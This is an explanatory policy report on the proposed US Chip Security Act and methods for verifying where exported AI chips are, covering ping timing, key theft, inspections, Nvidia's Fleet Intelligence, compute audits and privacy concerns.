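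Companies that sell chip-tracking technology have also endorsed the bill. A legal requirement to track chips would give them customers in every country that buys American AI chips. They know the technology well, but their claims that it is ready deserve as much caution as chipmakers' claims that it isn't.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

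Foster added that Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the only source is one politician with an interest in the bill. His account is still believable, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

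Foster and the trade association could both be right. Nvidia may be able to write software that reports a chip's location, but nobody has yet shown that such software can withstand smugglers who physically have the chip. "Untested" fairly describes electronic checks for export enforcement, since no regulator is known to use them, but not inspections and inventories, which the United States has required for decades and which the March and June texts also allow. The association's objection would be much stronger against a law that required ping-based checks.

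### Would foreign buyers choose other chips?

Opponents also argue that tracking would drive foreign customers away from American chips. A bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Tokyo may not want hardware that reports to a foreign government, even if it reports only its location. China used this fear in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. China had its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, so the episode is weak evidence of how Germany or Japan would react.

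In the next few years, most buyers in allied countries would have trouble replacing Nvidia's chips. AMD and Google, the main alternatives, are also American companies, and their data center chips would generally face the same requirement. Huawei sells AI chips, but BIS has warned that using some of them may violate US law, and a European government worried about foreign surveillance would be unlikely to feel safer with a Chinese supplier.

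The objection is more serious over the long term, because European and Asian governments might respond to a tracking law by funding their own chips, as India funded its own supercomputer, the Param. The June amendment would require Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. But the waiver would be available only once foreign chips had reached a "sufficient volume", and some customers would already have left by then.

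Supporters reply that tracking could let the United States sell more chips abroad. If BIS could see that a server had stayed in Malaysia, it would have less reason to refuse a license or limit the number of servers. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have these mechanisms. Accepting tracking in return for looser controls is a sensible trade for buyers in countries that the November rule added to the licensing system, because they already have to satisfy BIS and an electronic check might be easier than waiting months for a license. But the amendment requires only recommendations, so a Malaysian company could accept tracking and still have to wait for its license.

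The offer is worth much less to companies in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which generally need no license. They might benefit indirectly if tracking made another worldwide licensing system less likely. A German cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could also gain there, but in Frankfurt it would have a new duty to prove where its servers were and would get no easier access to chips in return.

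## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

With ping-based location verification, a regulator can estimate how far away an AI chip is by sending it a message over the internet and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within four milliseconds cannot be in China.

Satellite navigation is much more precise but unsuitable for most data centers. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls, according to Transformer, and anyone who controls the building can feed the receiver a false signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne that much of the later debate draws on, puts the cost of faking a signal at about $200. GPS is usually accurate to within 3 to 100 meters, methods based on cell towers or Wi-Fi routers to within 50 to 500 meters,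 and timing to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. IAPS still prefers timing because a smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

### From a secret key to a distance

A check takes a fraction of a second and goes like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key, which never leaves the chip.
2. After the chip is installed, a landmark server at a known place sends it a random number and starts a timer.
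3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time.
6. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number is different each time, so nobody can replay an old reply. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 pings in a row. The shortest time is the most informative because a busy network can only slow a reply.

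Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages along. This is safe as long as the processor can't read the key or sign anything itself.

The calculation in the last step needs only the signal speed *v* and the round-trip time *t*:

distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. In fiber, *v* is about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a reply takes six milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. It is usually much closer, since cables take detours, routers queue messages and the chip needs time to sign. A regulator worried about radio links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond instead.

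An owner trying to hide a chip could delay its replies, making it appear farther away. That would not help a smuggler, who needs a chip in China to look as if it were in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that long delays would attract attention by widening the area of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe.

Internet traffic typically travels at about four ninths of the speed of light, or some 67 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. The unsigned outline recommends that landmarks ping each other regularly to measure what distance a given delay normally represents. A six-millisecond reply would then suggest a distance of up to 400 kilometers, which is more useful than the physical limit of 600. But IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald both warn that a smuggler with a fast private line could beat the normal speed and make the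 chip look closer than it is. A circle based on the physical limit is larger, but the chip must be inside it however fast the line is.

### A server in Cologne and a server in Singapore

Suppose a cloud company runs a server in Cologne, in western Germany, about 150 kilometers from a landmark in Frankfurt. The fastest possible reply through fiber would take 1.5 milliseconds. The landmark measures 4 milliseconds, because the cable is not straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. The server must therefore be within 400 kilometers of Frankfurt, or within 600 if the regulator allows for radio links.

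The nearest part of China, the western edge of Xinjiang, is about 5,100 kilometers from Frankfurt. A reply from there would take at least 51 milliseconds through fiber, and 34 even at the full speed of light. The regulator could therefore accept fairly slow replies from Cologne and still be sure that the server had not gone to China. But the measurement does not prove that the server is in Germany, since Brussels, Zurich and Amsterdam are less than 400 kilometers from Frankfurt.

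If a server is licensed for a data center in Singapore and a landmark elsewhere in the city receives its reply after two milliseconds, the server is at most 200 kilometers from the landmark. Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the server again can't be in China. Even a reply after 12 milliseconds would rule out China.

Johor Bahru in Malaysia, on the other hand, is only about 25 kilometers from central Singapore, across a narrow strait. Moving the server there would lengthen the round trip by about a quarter of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in internet traffic can easily hide. The Indonesian island of Batam is almost as close. Under the November 2026 rule, moving the server to either country would be a reexport and would generally need a new license, but BIS could not detect the move from the ping. A license usually names a particular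 building, and the ping can confirm only the region.

How much room for error a check has depends on how far the landmark is from the nearest restricted country. For China, the approximate figures are:

| Landmark in | Nearest Chinese province or region | Distance | Shortest possible reply from there through fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Xinjiang | 5,100 km | 51 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
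| Tokyo | Jilin | 1,100 km | 11 ms |
| Seoul | Liaoning | 350 km | 3.5 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian | 180 km | 1.8 ms |

Europe and Japan are therefore easy cases. If an honest data center in Taiwan took three milliseconds to reply, timing from Taipei alone could not show that its servers were in Taiwan rather than mainland China. South Korea has the additional problem that North Korea, which is also under a US arms embargo, begins only about 40 kilometers from Seoul.

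More landmarks can narrow down the chip's location, since it must be inside all of their circles. The unsigned outline calls for especially dense coverage around Taiwan and along the Korean border. It also suggests that sites near a border could install antennas for authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system.

A landmark in the data center could in principle show which building the chip is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a secure processor attached to each AI chip, notes that a nearby landmark can make the measurement very precise. A round trip of a hundredth of a millisecond would put the chip within one kilometer of the landmark. But the chip would have to sign its replies in a very short and predictable time, and the regulator would have to make sure that nobody moved the landmark along with the servers.

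### How slow may an honest reply be?

A real system needs a cutoff for replies that take too long. If the cutoff is strict, honest owners will fail the check whenever the network is busy. A generous cutoff could let a chip pass from hundreds of kilometers away, because someone at the approved site could forward the messages to it over a fast line.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this slack by replacing the internet connection with a private 5G mobile network. The radio and the key would be built into the same package as the AI chip, so that messages never pass through the owner's server. In simulation, the idea failed on ordinary 5G because the time for an honest reply varied from about 27 to 57 milliseconds. With a 5G service designed for short delays, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the cutoff shrank to 2.6 milliseconds. At 100 kilometers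 per millisecond, a diverted chip might still go undetected within about 260 kilometers. The simulated system rejected every reply forwarded from 300 kilometers away.

Ordinary 5G could do this only at 2,000 kilometers. The improvement is large, but Rajaraman and colleagues simulated only one device per mobile cell, and a data center may have thousands. Their system would also need new chips and a licensed mobile operator at each approved site. It could not be ready for the first deadline in the June version of the Chip Security Act, and it would not help with servers already in Frankfurt or Osaka.

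The paper's treatment of false alarms applies to any ping system, though. It sets the cutoff so that one in 1,000 replies from chips that haven't moved arrives too late. A data center with 10,000 chips, each answering a ping every hour, would send 240,000 replies a day. About 240 of them would fail even if no chip had moved, which is more than any regulator could investigate.

Rajaraman and colleagues would therefore flag a chip only if at least nine of its last 1,000 replies failed. A chip at its declared location has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged if the failures are independent, but in a real data center they often won't be. A damaged cable could delay the replies of all 10,000 chips for a week, and the automatic rule would flag every one of them, though a person looking at the data would probably recognize the pattern at once.

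The design also stops a chip from computing until it passes another check, so a network failure would disable machines that had never moved.

### If someone steals the key

A signature shows only that the signer had the key. If a smuggler extracted the key from a chip, a decoy computer at the approved site could answer every ping correctly and on time while the chip ran in China. The landmark would still time the replies accurately, but it would be measuring the decoy's location.

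James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by people who physically have the chip, and they consider it possible to extract the keys with specialized laboratory equipment. An attacker would have to do this for every diverted chip, which is probably beyond a small reseller but might be feasible for a state agency.

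Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer runs a special program on it many times, each with a different starting number, and records the results. Later, a landmark picks one of those numbers and checks whether the chip's result matches the record. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, Tee and Happel matched 98.8 percent of single runs to the correct chip. When they used the better of two runs, they got every one right.

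Twenty-four chips are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands a registry would have to tell apart. Tee and Happel also have yet to establish whether a fingerprint survives shipping, temperature changes and years of use. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just one percent would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 kilometers. The method could help confirm which chip had answered, but it would need very steady running times to also show where the chip was.

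The landmarks are another possible weak point, since anyone who controlled one could report false times. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method that combines signed pings from many landmarks and still gives a reliable location when some are compromised. A smuggler would then have to take over a large fraction of the network to fake a chip's location.

### Prototypes and field tests

Engineers have built a basic version of ping-based verification for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who give no accuracy figure for it. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a method based on delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers. The method will reportedly appear first on the Blackwell generation. Customers install the software voluntarily and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can also disable or remove it. It can therefore help a cloud company keep track of its own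 equipment, but it does not work against a smuggler.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports the test closest to a regulator's situation. The test used AI chips rented from a cloud provider and timed messages between the machine and measuring stations with published positions around the world. The timing was consistent with the chip's true site and ruled out nine of 11 other data center locations. One of the 169 stations that responded reported an impossibly short time, evidently because it was registered in the wrong place, and was excluded from the analysis.

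This is a fair demonstration that the principle works on rented AI hardware. However, two false locations remained possible, so a correct result can still leave more than one candidate. The test also didn't include anyone trying to deceive the measuring stations.

Researchers have measured accuracy more thoroughly on ordinary computers. The unsigned outline cites a European experiment that located machines to within about 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks, and an American one, from the work on *BFT-PoLoc*, that achieved similar precision with 450. A regulator could distinguish Germany from China with an error of 100 kilometers, but could not reliably distinguish Singapore from neighboring Malaysia.

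Both experiments took place in regions with dense, well-connected networks. In countries with fewer connections, messages between two domestic cities may travel through a foreign one, which lengthens the delay and enlarges the circle. Tests in Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam would therefore be more informative about smuggling than further tests in Europe. According to the outline, accuracy in permitted countries still "requires empirical validation".

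### Inspectors, cameras and chips by courier

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares pings with other ways of checking a chip's location. CSET's four criteria are that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

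Avellar and Grunewald, who looked for methods that could be ready in about a year, rate effectiveness and intrusiveness separately.

| Method | CSET's judgment | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Intrusiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Meets all four criteria | High | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Meets all four criteria | High | Invasive |
| Return of sampled chips | Falls short | High | Relatively invasive |
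| Remote video | Falls short | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Document checks | Not one of its five categories | Low | Not invasive |
| Operator's own inventory software | Falls short | Not rated | Not rated |

The two teams agree on pings and inspections. They disagree most about the return of sampled chips, a method in which the regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or another approved office. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from China in time.

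Sampling is very good at finding large diversions but usually misses small ones. If a company has 1,000 chips on its books and has secretly sold 300, a request for ten random chips will miss all the sold ones only about 3 percent of the time. If it has sold ten, the same request will miss all of them about 90 percent of the time.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small, since data centers replace faulty chips anyway. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. But a smuggler might put the right serial number on the wrong chip, and embassy staff would need training to notice. This weakness probably explains CSET's lower opinion. An ally's government might also object to a rule requiring its companies to send parts of their computers to an American embassy.

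Auditors can check servers by video, which is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Fixed cameras can film the servers continuously, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to pass off a recording as live. Avellar and Grunewald still regard AI-generated live video as a serious threat and suggest placing each camera in view of another.

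A document check depends on the documents being genuine, and an operator's signed statement that all its chips are present depends on the operator being honest. The June version of the Chip Security Act would accept such statements from some companies. A statement has some value if the operator would lose a lot by lying. A German university or a large American cloud provider would risk its reputation and future chip deliveries, but a shell company that plans to disappear in six months has little to lose.

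Inspectors can learn more on site than any of these methods can reveal. They can count the racks, ask who uses them, and notice an empty hall. But they can visit only a few sites, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that thousands of dummy servers were kept ready to show them. A dummy could not pass a ping test, because it has no key to sign a reply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use the same signing feature during a visit. They could switch on a server and have its chips identify themselves, instead of relying on the stickers.

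### Costs, and the case for a combination

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now budget up to $1 million just to develop the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even $12.5 million is less than 3 percent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027.

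CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The number of landmarks is one reason estimates vary so much. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), by Mark Dalton, reports that CSET considered networks of 39 to 500 landmarks. A small network could distinguish Germany from China, but useful results near China's borders would require a large one. The estimates for firmware and landmarks also leave out the work of data centers, which would have to open their firewalls to the pings, and of BIS, which would have to investigate the chips that failed the check.

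CSET compared pings with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions and calculating how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Pings found at least as many as inspections in every scenario. The result is plausible because a landmark, unlike an inspector, can check another thousand chips at almost no extra cost. However, it depends on the range of assumptions, and no one has yet tested those assumptions by running a ping system against real smugglers.

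CSET recommends combining a ping system with a small number of inspections. The pings would cover every connected chip continuously, and inspectors would visit sites where something looked wrong. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar sequence, with a video check between the pings and an inspection. If 500 chips at a data center in Kuala Lumpur stopped replying, an auditor could first ask for a live video tour and travel there only if the operator's explanation was unconvincing.

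CSET proposes that companies at first choose any method that meets its criteria, and that BIS decide after a test period whether to prescribe one. It also warns that the shortcomings of location verification "have received insufficient attention to date". CSET expects a ping system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Some supporters of the Chip Security Act make stronger claims. The benefit of a ping system would depend on BIS having enough investigators to follow the leads.

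### Chips that do not answer

A ping system works only for chips that have power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it would not detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap because smugglers in the known cases mostly moved servers before anyone had installed them. Honest buyers may also leave new servers in their boxes, so a regulator could not treat every unresponsive chip as missing.

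The trackers that US agents hide in selected shipments close only a small part of this gap. A rule could also set a deadline for each new chip to answer its first ping. If a server went from a warehouse in Thailand to China, its chips would miss the deadline. BIS would then learn that something was wrong, though perhaps months later and without knowing where the server was.

Some data centers are deliberately "air-gapped", meaning their machines have no connection to outside networks. Military agencies, hospitals and companies with valuable secrets may use such systems. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund argues that on-site audits would protect these users, because the Chip Security Act does not prescribe a particular technology. An air-gapped laboratory in Japan could stay disconnected, but it would have to let an auditor into the building.

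Machines in an isolated network could also check each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm that their neighbors are still there. If someone removed one server, the others would detect its absence, but the check would still succeed if someone moved the whole group together.

Older chips present a different difficulty. Ping systems would use a secure area of the chip that holds the key and is separate from the rest of the computer. Not every chip under export controls has one, as the R Street Institute points out, citing CSET. There are three places where the signing could happen:

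- Ordinary software would be cheapest, but it is the easiest to tamper with.
- New hardware would be the most secure, but it cannot be added to chips that are already in use.
- A firmware update would be more secure than ordinary software and would reach many existing chips.

CSET recommends using firmware to check a chip's location. Dalton objects that opening a path from the network into the chip's most protected area would give hackers a new target. A function that only signs a random number would be less dangerous than general remote access, but engineers have made mistakes in simpler functions, and an error in this one could affect every chip that received the update.

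For chips without a secure area, someone could attach a separate device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developing such a device would take one to two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. A new generation of chips with better security would take at least two years. Retrofitting also requires knowing where the old chips are, and owners of smuggled chips will not bring them in.

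Most chips that do not respond to pings will have an innocent explanation. Chips break, data centers close for repairs, and a new firewall setting can block pings to an entire building. At the replacement rate measured at the American supercomputing center, an operator with 10,000 chips would take about 45 out of service each year.

The unsigned outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before raising an alarm, and requiring owners to report chips they sell or scrap. For an owner in an allied country, this reporting could become the main burden of a ping system. A cloud company in Frankfurt might pass every location check but still have to explain each year why several dozen of its chips no longer respond to pings.

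## What else would regulators see, and who would hold the records?

A ping shows a regulator roughly where a chip is and that it has power and a network connection. It does not show how hard the chip is working or what it is computing. To learn that, the regulator would need data from the owner, the chip designer or the cloud company that rents the chip out, and US rules currently require little of that data.

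| Question | What a ping shows | What else a regulator would need | US rules and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | The greatest possible distance from a landmark | An inspection or a landmark on site, to identify the building | Inventory logs for Data Center Validated End Users; tracking under the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law |
| Is it switched on and connected? | Yes, if it replies | The owner's explanation of missing replies | No general duty to report this |
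| How heavily is someone using it? | Nothing | Readings of utilization or power, or billing records | No general duty to report this; the November rule limits the capacity that some customers may receive without a license |
| What is it computing? | Nothing | Access to programs, or reliable information about the customer | Bans on some uses, but no routine reports on programs |

The rules on use mostly depend on what companies know about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that Americans may need a license to help train an AI model if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from a D:5 country. Licenses for chip sales to China require the licensee to document downstream users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). None of this lets BIS see the programs themselves.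 The old supercomputer safeguard plans did, and BIS could write similar terms into a license for AI servers.

### What regular pings give away

Suppose a cloud company in Frankfurt has 10,000 chips and a landmark server pings each of them once an hour. Whoever runs the landmark can learn the size of the fleet by counting the keys that reply. If 2,000 new keys appear in March, the company has expanded. If all the replies stop at 2 a.m. and resume at 5, the data center has probably had an outage or closed for maintenance.

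Even if the landmark pinged each chip only once a day, with the pings spread evenly over 24 hours, it would contact about 417 of the 10,000 chips every hour, so an hour-long outage would leave a gap of about 417 replies. Pinging the whole fleet at the same hour each day could conceal most outages, but the system would still record the number of chips.

An idle chip responds to a ping just as a busy one does, so pings can show a regulator whether a server is switched on but not whether it is being used. If the company switched on 10,000 chips and found no customers for them, its ping record would look the same as that of a fully booked data center.

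### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that collects much more. It announced the tool in December 2025, describing it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring the usage, configuration and errors of a customer's chips. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer sees the results on a dashboard.

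Nvidia's documentation for the agent (2026) lists power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and error codes for each AI chip, along with data on the server's ordinary processors, disks and network traffic. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear on the dashboard within about five minutes, and the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia's service can therefore hold a year's record of when each enrolled server was on and how heavily it was used. The readings do not include the customer's programs or data.

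Location is a less settled part of the product. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story in The Star, reported that the software's timing checks would locate a chip about as well as other internet services can. But Nvidia's May 2026 release announcement focuses on inventory, health and integrity. In the user guide, customers sort their own machines into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. These labels are not evidence of location, because a smuggler could list a server in Shenzhen under "Kuala Lumpur".

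The integrity check is harder to fake. Once a day, or on request, the chip signs a description of its own configuration, and Nvidia compares it with the expected values. A match confirms that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

Fleet Intelligence has been generally available for free since May 2026, but it is no longer optional for everyone. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that providers in Southeast Asia had to join the program to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence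 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia now calls the tool a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance.

As worded, the plan would cover a neocloud in Frankfurt or Osaka that needs no US license. Its supplier would impose the duty, so breaking it would not in itself violate the EAR, but the company could lose access to the chips its business depends on. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use the software if that helped customers get approval.

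Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data center chips, which is a small part of what the company has sold. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

The arrangement could also give BIS access to more records. A German company with no American business might ignore a letter from BIS about its servers, but Nvidia, as an American company, could not easily do so. Nvidia has already given US officials the names of data center operators in the Megaspeed case. If BIS asked Nvidia for a German customer's readings, the customer might not know.

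### Counting a cloud customer's computing

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to find out how much computing each customer has done. A cloud company would collect its billing records and its logs of which chips it assigned to whom. It would then calculate each customer's total and report it twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. As a check, the totals for all customers should match the chip-hours the company billed.

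The calculation multiplies four numbers:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 30 days contain about 2.59 million seconds. The total is 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ × 1,000, or roughly 10²⁴ operations. Meta used about 37 times as many operations to train its biggest Llama 3 model.

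Utilization is the least reliable of the four numbers. If the cloud company can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would accept a standard assumption or an estimate from power consumption. But a standard assumption would give the same total for a customer whose chips ran at 60 percent and one whose chips ran at 20 percent, even though the first did three times as much work.

The November 2026 rule doesn't require this calculation, because its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP concerns capacity. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 500 for a year stays below it and can do more than 30 times as much computation. BIS could check whether a customer exceeds the threshold using only contracts and assignment logs. An audit of total operations would be more useful if BIS wanted to limit how much training a customer could do over several months.

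Customers could evade such a limit by spreading their work over several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate the audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, and would use them only for large customers in high-risk places. They concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing power.

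The total also doesn't show what the computation was for, since 10²⁴ operations could go into training a language model or answering shoppers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how an inspector could find out more. Power readings alone probably aren't enough if a government is trying to hide what its chips are doing, but they are more useful if the inspector can temporarily see the code. Another method is to repeat part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results.

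An inspector who has confirmed most of the work can calculate an upper limit for the rest. In the example above, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspector has verified 700,000 of them, the remaining 20,000 could perform about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of what Meta's model took. Verifying the 700,000 is difficult. According to the 2024 paper, most of its methods would probably need years of research before inspectors could use them.

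US law does not currently require such audits of ordinary data centers abroad. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act called for the Commerce Department to study whether chips should be able to verify their workloads, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group that opposed the bill. This shows that some lawmakers were interested in more than the chips' location.

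### Who should run the checks?

CSET recommends that one organization be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even if the chip changes hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip designers set up the landmarks.

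| Who runs the pings | What the operator would learn | What BIS would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Approximate locations, uptime and fleet sizes | The same | A US agency would hold detailed data on allies' computing |
| Chip designer | The same for its own chips, and their utilization if it also runs monitoring software | What the company reports or BIS demands | The company would be reporting on its own customers |
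| Certified third party | Approximate locations, uptime and fleet sizes | What the rules tell it to report | BIS has no system yet for accrediting auditors |
| Host-country body | The same for chips on its own territory | What the host government agrees to pass on | Washington would have to trust the host government |

Nvidia has a clear conflict of interest, because it may lose billions of dollars in sales if it reports a large customer. It did put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, but only after auditing the company at the US government's request. Nvidia would also learn things that honest customers might prefer to keep private. Google and Amazon, for example, buy Nvidia's chips and also design competing ones, so they would have good reason not to show Nvidia how busy each data center is.

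A certified third party would have less to gain from such information. But if it were an American firm, BIS could demand its records just as it could demand Nvidia's. A German cloud company would therefore want to know where the operator was based and how independent it was.

Giving the job to a host-country body would do the most to address that concern. A German agency could run the landmarks in Germany, keep the records there and tell BIS only about chips that might have gone missing. The June version of the Chip Security Act might allow this, because it is flexible about data localization laws. A similar arrangement worked badly for the United States in China, where ministries insisted on doing the supercomputer checks themselves. The United States has much less reason to suspect that Germany or Japan would hide a diversion to China, so the arrangement seems workable there. The choice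 would be harder in countries where US officials already suspect the authorities of tolerating smuggling.

### Every location, or only the failures?

An operator need not report everything it knows. At one extreme, it could send BIS the estimated location of every chip every day. For the company with 10,000 chips, that would be 3.65 million entries a year, nearly all showing that nothing had happened. At the other extreme, BIS would hear only about proven diversions. The CAIS Action Fund describes the Chip Security Act this way, with companies running the whole process and notifying the government only after confirming a diversion.

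Reporting every failed check lies between the two. BIS would hear about every chip that technicians removed and every long outage, which would reveal something about the company's operations. If the operator first asked for an explanation and discarded the innocent cases, BIS might hear nothing about an honest company for years.

The drawback is that BIS would miss patterns. If three small buyers in different countries each lost 20 chips bought from the same reseller, each case might look like an ordinary fault. Someone who could see all three would probably investigate the reseller. Leaving confirmation to companies also assumes that their staff are honest, but the defendants in the Super Micro case include a co-founder of the manufacturer. A reasonable compromise would be to have an independent operator report every failure that the owner had not explained within, say, 30 days.

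The pings give only a rough location, but this protects privacy less than it seems to, because the operator needs a list of where each chip should be to judge whether a reply is acceptable. If the list contains street addresses, anyone who can read it knows exactly where the chips are supposed to be. A list that named only the country would reveal much less.

### The backdoor dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely.

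Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by August 12, Chinese authorities had nevertheless sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The accusation rested on a claim about what Nvidia could build, which is not evidence that the H20 contained it.

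Nvidia published a longer answer that month, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It did not object to monitoring software used with customers' "knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description well when it was optional. A neocloud that must install it to get chips still knows about it, but its consent means less.

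The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers might exploit a flaw in the tracking function to locate chips in government and military systems, or to disrupt them. American and allied customers would share this risk because they would have the same hardware as everyone else. Older chips might keep a flaw for years. The center also objects to the original bill's study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which it considers a step toward a kill switch.

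Both Nvidia and the center cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to listen. The following year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. Hardly anyone adopted the chip. The center mistakenly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorized access. Blaze's discovery is better evidence that owners may find ways around a required function than that outsiders will exploit it.

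The CAIS Action Fund replies that the comparison fails because Clipper existed to read private communications, whereas ping software could not read what a chip is computing. The software would use the signing feature that modern AI chips already have. The group adds in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that chips already transmit large amounts of temperature and power data. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products' security.

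The reply is convincing on kill switches, because a landmark needs only a signed answer from the chip, and giving one doesn't require the power to turn the chip off. Nvidia says its own monitoring service can read data from the chips but not control them. Customers can inspect the agent's published code to see what it collects, but the code doesn't show what Nvidia later does with the data on its servers.

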